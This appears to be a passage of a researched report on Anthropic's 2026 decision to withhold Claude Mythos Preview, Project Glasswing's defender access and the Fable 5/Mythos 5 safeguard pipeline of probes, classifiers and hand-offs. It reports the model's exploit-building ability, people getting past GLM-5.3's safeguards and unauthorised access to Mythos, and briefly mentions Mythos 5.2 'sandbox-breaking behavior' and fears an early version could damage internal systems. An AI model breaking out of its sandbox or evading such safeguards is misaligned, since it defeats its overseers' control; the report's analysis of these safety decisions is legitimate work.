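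A company has good reasons not to correct such a mistake. Meta's shares fell 2% on the day of the Journal's report, in a year when it planned to spend about $72 billion, mostly on AI. Investors who believed that Behemoth was too dangerous to release would have concluded that the money had bought something powerful. A company short of chips may also prefer not to tell customers who are deciding whether to rely on it. But safety isn't always the most flattering explanation. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares, openly said that it was moving computing power to more valuable work, which made it look financially disciplined.

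None of the three companies is known to have cited safety as the reason, which bears on how much to believe a company that does. The imaginary observer described earlier became only slightly more confident of a safety motive after hearing an announcement, going from 30% to 34%, because companies with other motives would make the same announcement 75% of the time. If they would make it only 30% of the time, the observer's confidence would rise to 56%. Three cases can't show which figure is closer to the truth, particularly since a company that had passed off a failed model as dangerous would not appear among the known failures.

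### Signs to look for

| Sign | If the results were weak | If cost or chips decided | If safety decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | The company publishes its own scores and lets nobody check them | The model does well, but a cheaper one comes close | Outside testers confirm a dangerous ability |
| Prices and limits | Little to learn | High prices and caps on use for everyone | Access depends on who the customer is or what they ask for |
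| Other products | The company reworks the whole model family | It also cuts harmless products | It leaves harmless products alone |
| Staff | The model's engineers leave or lose control of the project | The team moves to more profitable work | Safety staff describe the danger, even after leaving |
| What ends the delay | A retrained or redesigned model | Cheaper serving or more chips | New safeguards, or evidence that the danger was smaller |

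Most of these signs can mislead when taken alone. The Sora app was invitation-only at first, which resembles a staged release, but the limits on use were better evidence of why access was restricted. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that free users could make about five 10-second videos a day, while subscribers paying $200 a month got longer and sharper ones. Longer and more realistic videos are more useful for deception, so a company rationing Sora for safety probably wouldn't have sold them to anyone who could pay.

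Staff departures are weaker evidence, because people leave after all kinds of decisions. Sora's head, Bill Peebles, announced his resignation on 17 April, less than a month after OpenAI announced the closure. In his parting message, he expressed pride in the team's responsible launch and argued that a research lab needs "entropy" to thrive, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from 'side quests'* (2026). If that was a complaint, it was about the company's narrower focus, not danger. OpenAI's other cuts are more informative, because fear of deepfakes doesn't explain why it also halted a shopping checkout and folded its science group into other research teams.

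A high price per token does not always mean a high cost per job. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* estimated that Claude Mythos Preview might cost five times as much per token as Opus but need fewer tokens for the same problem, which weakens the argument that Anthropic withheld the model because it lacked the computing power to serve it. The best evidence of why a company withheld a model usually comes months later, when the company gets more chips or finishes its safeguards and outsiders can see whether it then releases the model.

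## Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over why it was withheld

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, said that the model was unusually good at attacking computer systems, and kept it from the public. Nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. By then Anthropic had both strengthened its safeguards and signed contracts for many more chips, so the release alone does not show whether it had been waiting for better safeguards or more chips.

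### From February to June

An early version of the model showed signs of strength during training, and Anthropic worried that it might damage internal systems. The company therefore spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before, according to its *System Card* (2026). Staff got access on 24 February.

The public learned of the model when Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in a data store anyone could search. Anthropic confirmed the model existed, called it "a step change" and said a few customers were already trying it.

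Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April, with a 244-page system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published a system card for a model it was not selling to the public. Anthropic wrote in the card that it had decided against general release "largely due to these capabilities", meaning the model's cybersecurity skills. A group of partner organisations could use the model, but only for cybersecurity.

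Anthropic made a wider release conditional on better safeguards. Its classifiers monitored the partners' use but blocked nothing. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block plainly malicious requests, such as making computer worms, and most requests for exploits, which are working attacks built on a software flaw. Security staff also write exploits to test their own defences.

Anthropic stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, and it judged the catastrophic risks the policy covers to be low. Its wording also left room for other reasons. The system card's explanation included the word "largely", and in May 2026 Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at developing exploits was "one of our primary motivations" for the limited release.

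### Evidence that the ability was real

Earlier models could find flaws in software but could rarely exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's security researchers, reported a large change with Mythos Preview. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and published them in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Both reports compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then.

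| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox 147 browser (Carlini and colleagues) | 2 | 181 |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description, on the CyberGym benchmark (Anthropic) | 67% | 83% |
| Complete takeovers of open-source programs, from about 7,000 starting points (Carlini and colleagues) | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps finished in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network (AI Security Institute) | 16 | 22 |

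Mythos Preview's 181 successful attacks in the Firefox test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had already fixed in the next version, and nearly all of them relied on the same two flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across the tests, it turned four different flaws into attacks, while Opus 4.6 managed only one, and unreliably.

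Mythos Preview also found flaws that people had missed for years. One in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the related system FreeBSD, was 17 years old, and the model wrote an attack that used it to give a stranger full control of the machine. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, was less serious, and Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily turn it into an attack.

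Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. The company therefore could not easily sell the model's improved coding ability without also selling its improved hacking ability, unless it added safeguards.

Outsiders could not check most of the findings in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic published hashes, which are short codes computed from its private write-ups. When it releases a write-up, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the document has not changed since April. Anthropic also hired contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated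 from these reviews to more than a thousand further critical flaws. But they sent the contractors the most severe reports first, so the rest may be less accurate.

The AI Security Institute's results are better evidence, because Anthropic did not choose or grade the tasks. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the simulated network attack, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. No one was defending either network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

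In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first simulation could easily be luck. The second result means more because no model had finished that simulation before.

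### Small models and the same flaws

The security firm AISLE accepted Anthropic's results but disputed that achieving them required a restricted model. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that eight small, cheap models all spotted the FreeBSD flaw when given the piece of code that contained it. The smallest had 3.6 billion active parameters and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model worked it out in full, but several missed it, and one declared the code secure. AISLE sells a system that finds flaws using many different models, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the system matters more than the model.

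Readers objected that AISLE had done the hardest part by picking out the right code. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to looking for a needle next to a single straw instead of in a haystack. Another reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired code, and they raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs. One of the six models made no mistakes. If one function in 1,000 had a serious flaw (an invented figure), a tool that caught every flaw but also flagged two-thirds of sound functions would raise about 666 false alarms for each real flaw. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because repaired code looks a lot like flawed code.

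AISLE answered the first objection with a tool that searches a whole codebase. Its *System Over Model* reports that the tool found the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly, even with the smallest model. The flaw was public by then, so AISLE knew which codebase to search. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent researcher, clearbluejar, tried the tool on about 50 files with two free models. On a second run, the tool found the flaw but listed it among many false positives.

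These experiments refute the idea that only a model like Mythos Preview could find such flaws, but not Anthropic's stated reason for withholding it, which was mainly about exploits. Cheng and colleagues wrote that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Fort acknowledges that the experiments don't show small models doing this by themselves, though he expects that better tools would narrow the gap. If he is right that small models can find these flaws, withholding Mythos Preview did little to stop attackers from finding them, and it helped mainly by denying attackers a quick way to use them.

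### The case for a chip shortage

The best evidence that Anthropic lacked the chips is its own leaked March draft. Anthropic described the model there as "very expensive for us to serve", according to The Decoder, and said it was trying to make the model much more efficient before any general release. It also warned about the model's hacking ability in the same draft, so it had both concerns before anyone was arguing about its motives.

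Other signs also pointed to a shortage of chips. Claude's existing customers were already running into usage limits and outages. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about five times its prices for Opus. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a security researcher doubted Anthropic had the chips to serve the model at scale. OpenAI told investors much the same, according to *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* (Adepu), though as a rival it had an obvious reason to say so. The chips were also valuable for research. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

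The chip shortage then eased. In April Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, starting in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In May it began signing agreements with SpaceX. PitchBook (2026) puts the first deal at $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 chips. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 at $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% below the April prices. This order of events is consistent with Anthropic having waited for chips and lower costs.

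Danger and cost are hard to separate as reasons for withholding Mythos Preview because both may result from its size. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi attributes much of the improvement to Anthropic working out how to train a larger model. Larger models generally cost more to run, so whatever made Mythos Preview better at hacking probably also made it more expensive.

Still, a chip shortage doesn't explain the form of the restriction. Anthropic already had a price list, but it chose its customers and told them what they could use the model for instead of selling to whoever would pay. The $100 million in free usage it promised them doesn't rule out a shortage, because that was less than one day's revenue at Anthropic's June rate and needn't have used many chips.

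The June release separates the two explanations better. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Both models cost the same per token, so the cost of serving them cannot explain why the public got only Fable 5. Chips seem to have remained scarce, since *Behold Mythos!* reports that subscribers might have to pay extra for Fable 5 after 23 June. Anthropic was using charges to ration computing power, while it limited access to dangerous abilities by choosing who got them.

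The safeguards were still unfinished when Anthropic released the model in June, which suggests that they were at least one of the things holding up the launch. An Anthropic representative told Fortune (2026) that the filters might block some harmless requests at first, but that the company had wanted to release the model safely "as soon as we could". If chips had been the only obstacle, Anthropic would have had more time to refine the filters. The new chips were not all in place either, since Anthropic did not expect to have the full SpaceX capacity until December.

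### Publicity and the share sale

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, investors valued the company at about $380 billion, and it was reportedly preparing to go public. Nolan suggested that withholding the model could benefit Anthropic in the long run. Anthropic's warning about the model also advertised its power, and few customers had the chance to find its faults. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* compares Anthropic's warnings to those AI companies have made since GPT-2 in 2019, and points out that Anthropic kept releasing its other products on schedule.

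A company can seek publicity by telling the truth, so the model's abilities don't refute this explanation, but they do make a bluff unlikely. thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that a false claim would soon have backfired, since the partners included large companies that could try the model themselves.

A desire for publicity explains why Anthropic announced the model better than it explains why Anthropic restricted it. Anthropic could have published the same alarming test results and sold the model at a high price, which would have brought it both attention and revenue. If it had valued the model's forbidden reputation above sales, it could also have kept the model private until its shares began trading. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* described the June release as coming days before a potential record share sale, but trading did not begin until 19 November, five months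 later.

The publicity explanation can also account for releasing the model, because investors like revenue too, and Anthropic's annual rate of revenue had passed $47 billion by June. But if the explanation fits withholding the model and releasing it equally well, neither is much evidence for it. It is also unclear how badly Anthropic needed money. thezvi reports from the company's prospectus that by 30 June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Some of that may have arrived after April, so these figures don't settle whether Anthropic was worried about money when it decided to withhold the model.

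Anthropic could also have feared that rivals would copy the model through distillation. Amodei later wrote that distillation was generally not a major commercial threat. The June release is better evidence against this motive than his statement, because it let rivals get answers from a comparable model in most subjects.

### What the wait cost Anthropic

On 21 October, Amodei replied on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had questioned whether Anthropic still put safety first. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints the reply. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "Mythos-class models in February" but waited until June, when it had stronger safeguards, to make them generally available. He argued that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense, and that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".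 He added that the wait had given many companies time to secure their systems.

The decision to withhold the model probably delayed its release by less than four months. Fifteen weeks passed between the first internal use on 24 February and the release on 9 June, but the February model was an early version that Anthropic would have needed some weeks to finish and test before even an ordinary launch. If it would otherwise have launched on 7 April, the decision delayed the release by nine weeks.

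Anthropic also kept using the model itself throughout, so the lead it gave up was mainly commercial. It lost weeks in which it could have sold something that no competitor could match. Rivals narrowed the gap in that time, at least in hacking. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by May, the AI Security Institute had found both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ahead of its earlier trend, in which abilities doubled every 4.7 months. The newer Mythos Preview still beat GPT-5.5, so Anthropic kept some of its lead. Constantin's (2026) *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* reports that Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploits.

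How much money Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos Preview depends on how scarce its chips were. Suppose that some of them could have earned $150 million a month running the model (again, the figures are invented). If those chips were idle, withholding it cost $150 million a month. If they were already earning $100 million a month from Opus, it cost only $50 million. The stronger the case that Anthropic had no spare chips, the less money it gave up for safety, though it may also have lost customers who would have stayed if it had released the model.

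Anthropic's later results don't show the cost either. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi considered disappointing, but he blamed that on customers' dislike of some newer models and on stronger competition. He agreed that the decisions on Amodei's list had been expensive, but suspected that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice.

Internal records could show whether Amodei's account is right. A launch plan from before the hacking tests would show when Anthropic had meant to release the model and to whom. Records of chip use between April and June would show whether Anthropic could have served the model to the public. The most useful evidence would be the date the safeguards first passed Anthropic's own tests. His account looks right if they passed in early June, but wrong if they were ready in April and the model waited for SpaceX's chips.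 An outside evaluator embedded in the company could check these dates without publishing commercial secrets.

### How far safety decided the matter

Mythos Preview certainly had the capability, and a government tested it independently, which nobody did for the 2024 and 2025 cases. It remains uncertain how well the model would do against defended networks. Anthropic gave access only to its own staff and chosen partners. This also excluded people who wanted the model for harmless work such as ordinary programming, because Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted to block only the dangerous requests.

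Without the safety concern, Anthropic would probably have released the model publicly in April or May, since it had a working product, a price and willing buyers. But it may not have had enough chips to serve everyone, so the release would likely have come with high prices and tight limits on use.

Safety was therefore probably the deciding reason the public could not buy Mythos Preview in April at any price. The choice of customers, the limits on what they could do and the continued restriction of Mythos 5 are all better explained by safety than by a shortage of chips or a search for publicity. It is less clear that safety decided how long most customers waited. Many of them could not have afforded $125 per million tokens, and for them a cheaper model in June may have come no later than it would have without the safety concerns.

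## Who got early access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. It launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners and added about 150 more in June. Some companies used the model to fix their own code quickly. But open-source maintainers had fixed few of the flaws Anthropic found in their software by the time a Chinese company gave away a model with similar abilities.

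### Partners, money and rules

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners. They are the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $500,000 each if split equally among the 200 organisations eventually included. It also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The Apache Software Foundation, whose free software runs much of the web, announced a $1.5 million gift from Anthropic, apparently part of that sum.

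Partners could use the model only for security work, but this included a wide range of tasks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions writing patches, checking new code before release, running mock attacks, detecting intruders and rewriting old programs in safer languages. One bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

Anthropic chose the partners, looking for organisations whose code many others depend on. The June group covered more than 15 countries and brought in more power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

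### The argument for letting defenders go first

Anthropic borrowed the idea from how security researchers handle a single flaw. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker privately and waits to publish, customarily for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes out sooner. Publishing at once would help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker can use a flaw immediately, while the maker has to write and test a fix and get users to install it.

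Glasswing applies the same reasoning to a tool that finds flaws. Defenders who get the tool first can remove many flaws before attackers start looking, whereas releasing it to everyone on the same day would let attackers exploit what it finds while defenders are still working on patches. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says it had long thought it unrealistic to eliminate exploits entirely and had aimed to make them very expensive. After using the new models, it thought defenders could win decisively.

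The comparison is imperfect in two ways. A researcher who finds one flaw knows whom to tell, but a model can find flaws in almost any software, so its developer has to guess whose code matters most. The researcher also decides when to publish, but a developer's head start ends when a rival releases a similar model. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such a model within 6 to 12 months.

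### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. In April it fixed 423 security bugs in total, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to much better techniques for directing models and filtering their output.

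Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It found flaws in them much faster than they were fixed. The May count of fixes below comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the rest comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026).

| Anthropic's open-source scan | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
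|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Share of checked findings that Anthropic counted as real | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Flaws marked as fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger contained 5,276 distinct flaws in November, after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these, or about 4%. The fixes are only 0.6% of everything found, but that comparison is less fair because most of those findings had not yet reached a maintainer.

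The model found possible flaws faster than people could review and patch them. By October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow its reports so they had time to write patches. In May, Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had sent them by then. The average therefore left out repairs that took longer.

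The ledger also evidently omits at least some of the flaws that partners fixed in their own code, because Mozilla's 271 fixes exceed the ledger's total. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, could credit Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of those 442 flaws, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. That is possible, but attacks would also be rare if defenders had fixed the flaws in time. VulnCheck's doubts about the quality of the reports are harder to answer. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to decide on nine. One project can't show how accurate the reports are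 overall, but each false report takes time a maintainer could spend fixing a real flaw.

### How long the head start lasted

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so attackers can run one on their own machines, where no developer can monitor or block them. In October, the research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that the best such model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Adding that lag to Glasswing's launch date of 7 April puts the end of the head start between 7 October and 7 November.

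This estimate assumes that the usual lag applies to Mythos Preview, but it might not. Epoch AI considers the model a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws, which could take rivals longer to match. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of only four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But it warned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this result did not predict whether open models would match the latest jump.

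Z.ai came close to matching Mythos sooner than Epoch AI's average implies, at least on some tasks. In June it released GLM-5.2, which SecureWorld's *Alert* describes as roughly level with Mythos at finding flaws when pointed to the right code. It announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and released the weights about two weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that at first only selected security partners could use the model. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic treated the head start as over. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview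 "have now arrived".

The length of the head start therefore depends on what attackers needed the model to do, and on when a partner joined.

| Ability that attackers needed | When an open-weight model had it | Head start for April partners | Head start for June partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flaws in code someone has picked out | 13 June (GLM-5.2) | 10 weeks | Under 2 weeks |
| Building working attacks, on Anthropic's test | About 28 August (GLM-5.3) | 20 weeks | 12 weeks |
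| Matching Mythos Preview overall, at Epoch AI's lag | 7 October to 7 November (projected) | 26 to 31 weeks | 18 to 23 weeks |

All these figures are based on the assumptions that attackers could not get the same help earlier, for instance by getting past a closed model's safeguards, and that they could use a new open model on the day it came out. Setting one up takes some time and skill, so the real head start may have been slightly longer.

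Twenty weeks is enough for a company that fixes its own code. Suppose it finds a flaw four weeks after getting access, fixes it in two and waits four more for customers to install the update. It is safe after ten weeks. An open-source flaw found at the same time might wait eight weeks for someone to verify it and 13 for a patch, and then users need the same four weeks to update. That makes 29 weeks, nine too many. (Apart from the two-week repair and the 13 weeks, which match Anthropic's average and the 90-day custom, I have made these numbers up.)

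The last step, getting users to update, matters more than it used to. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. A published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is, so users may be in more danger until they install it than they were before it was published.

### Whether the restriction held

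In April 2026, the month Glasswing began, people without authorisation gained access to Mythos Preview. This is less serious than a theft of the weights would be, but it means that a list of approved partners may not include everyone who can use a model.

Each new partner helps more defenders but weakens the restriction by raising the chance that an outsider gets in. If each organisation had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in over some period (an invented figure), and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one breach would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

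In August, Anthropic began sharing the benefits more widely by offering code scans by Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through its own security product. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that customers see the results but cannot give the model instructions directly. An intruder in a customer's account would still find a list of flaws, which is dangerous, but could not freely direct the model against another target.

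### Who gets to decide

Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, approved of the June expansion but questioned whether AI companies should run such partnerships. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, she asked what it means for cybersecurity when these companies set the terms and decide whom to invite. Anthropic worked with the US government before expanding the programme, but that does not make the company answerable to the government, and its announcements describe no way for a rejected organisation to appeal. The usual defence of letting companies choose is that somebody had to do it quickly, and that researchers who find flaws have always decided whom to tell.

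Anthropic also favoured large American organisations at first. All eleven launch partners are American. When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, the European Union's cybersecurity agency was reportedly still negotiating its access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. Counting the people an attack might affect also puts small countries at a disadvantage. An attack on the power grid of a country with 5 million people would affect far fewer than 100 million people, however disastrous it was there.

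Organisations outside the programme still benefit when a partner fixes software they use. A small clinic, for example, can install a Microsoft update without having access to Mythos Preview. But it gets no help with software made specially for it, and it may lack the staff to install updates promptly. Ji considered it an open question how much organisations with fewer resources would gain.

Some partners also stood to profit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Mythos Preview through their cloud services, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that had no access. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic was in effect selling protection against a threat it was publicising. The developer jyn, who thinks Glasswing did a lot of good, noted that it became a paid product after the initial funding. These sales meant Anthropic gave up less by restricting the model, so the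 restriction is weaker evidence that safety came first. They don't prove a bad motive, since selling scans probably reaches more defenders than a free programme could.

Some open-source maintainers argued that everyone should have access. They often work without pay on code that large companies depend on. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. The objection is that attackers would get the model too, and that maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

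Maintainers might handle those reports faster if they had the model, since it can write patches as well as find flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its security product in the spring, customers used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process. This is a reason to give maintainers access sooner, which can be done without giving it to everyone.

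In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the dispute no longer mattered because open models were catching up. For building attacks, this was premature by only about two months. Once Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, both attackers and maintainers whom Anthropic had not chosen could use a similar model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

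## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released its successor under two names. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to organisations Anthropic had vetted, starting with the Glasswing partners. The two are the same model, but their safeguards let through different requests. Outsiders can therefore compare what the public gets with what the model can do when the safeguards are relaxed, which no earlier case allowed.

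### The same weights under two names

Anthropic's system card for the June release describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Anthropic said that version 5.1 of each, released on 1 September, also had "identical model weights". *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 November, again describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has been on public sale throughout, except for a withdrawal in June that the US government ordered.

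Mythos has fewer limits than Fable, but vetted users still get only the abilities that Anthropic has approved for their field. In June, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity limits for Glasswing partners. It planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry limits but keep the cybersecurity ones.

### What happens to a request

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 to write a working attack on a browser flaw. Anthropic checks the request in stages:

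1. As the model processes the request, a small program called a probe reads its internal activity. The probe screens all traffic.
2. If the probe flags something, it passes the conversation to a classifier, in this case a second language model trained to recognise harmful hacking requests.
3. The verdicts of the probe and the classifier together determine whether to block the request.
4. If they let it through, Fable answers. If they block it in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and a notice tells the user which model replied.

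When a request is blocked, developers using the API get a refusal by default, with a code giving the category of the problem. They can choose to have Opus answer these requests automatically.

For cybersecurity, the probe needs the model's internal activity to work, so *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, can't be quite right that flagged prompts never reach Fable. The checks also continue through a long job. In one test, Anthropic gave the model up to 300 turns to attack the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average.

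Fable's other safeguards cover biology, chemistry, distillation and the building of rival AI models. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, the limit on rival models at launch made Fable less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier model, without a notice or a hand-off. Anthropic had described this limit in its system card, but users who ran into it could not have known whether poor results came from the limit or from a lack of ability. By 11 June Anthropic had replaced it with an ordinary hand-off to Opus.

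### How a hand-off can look like a weak model

A hand-off can mislead even when it is visible. Anthropic's classifiers flagged its hacking tests of Fable 5 so consistently that Anthropic considers the model nearly identical to Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, and it published no separate scores for Fable 5. The table therefore compares Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

| Hacking test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8, which answers for Fable 5 |
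|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working exploit for Firefox 147 | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Average milestones reached in attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Complete takeovers of open-source programs, from about 830 starting points | 13 | 0 |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

A tester who tried the Firefox task in Anthropic's app and missed the notice would conclude that the company's best public model could hardly write an exploit. Professional testers faced a similar problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch to Opus in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. To get Fable's own score, testers had to search the logs and separate out the tasks that Opus had done.

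The gap between the two models is tenfold for writing Firefox exploits but under six percentage points for reproducing known flaws. The public mainly lacks help in turning a flaw into an attack, the ability that had worried Anthropic most in Mythos Preview. The gap almost disappears where the safeguards rarely intervene. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the difference to tasks the safeguards interrupted.

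Anthropic still sends Fable's blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, although it now sends blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5. A likely reason is that Opus 5 wrote working Firefox exploits in 52.4% of attempts, so it might provide much of the help the block is meant to prevent.

Mythos's lead over Anthropic's other models also narrowed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the two roughly equal, in a footnote, on its other tests of this ability. By November, a security team approved for Mythos may have gained more from the relaxed limits than from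 the stronger model.

### Harmless requests that Fable blocked

Anthropic knew in June that the limits would catch harmless work. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, said at the launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. In its launch post, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal".

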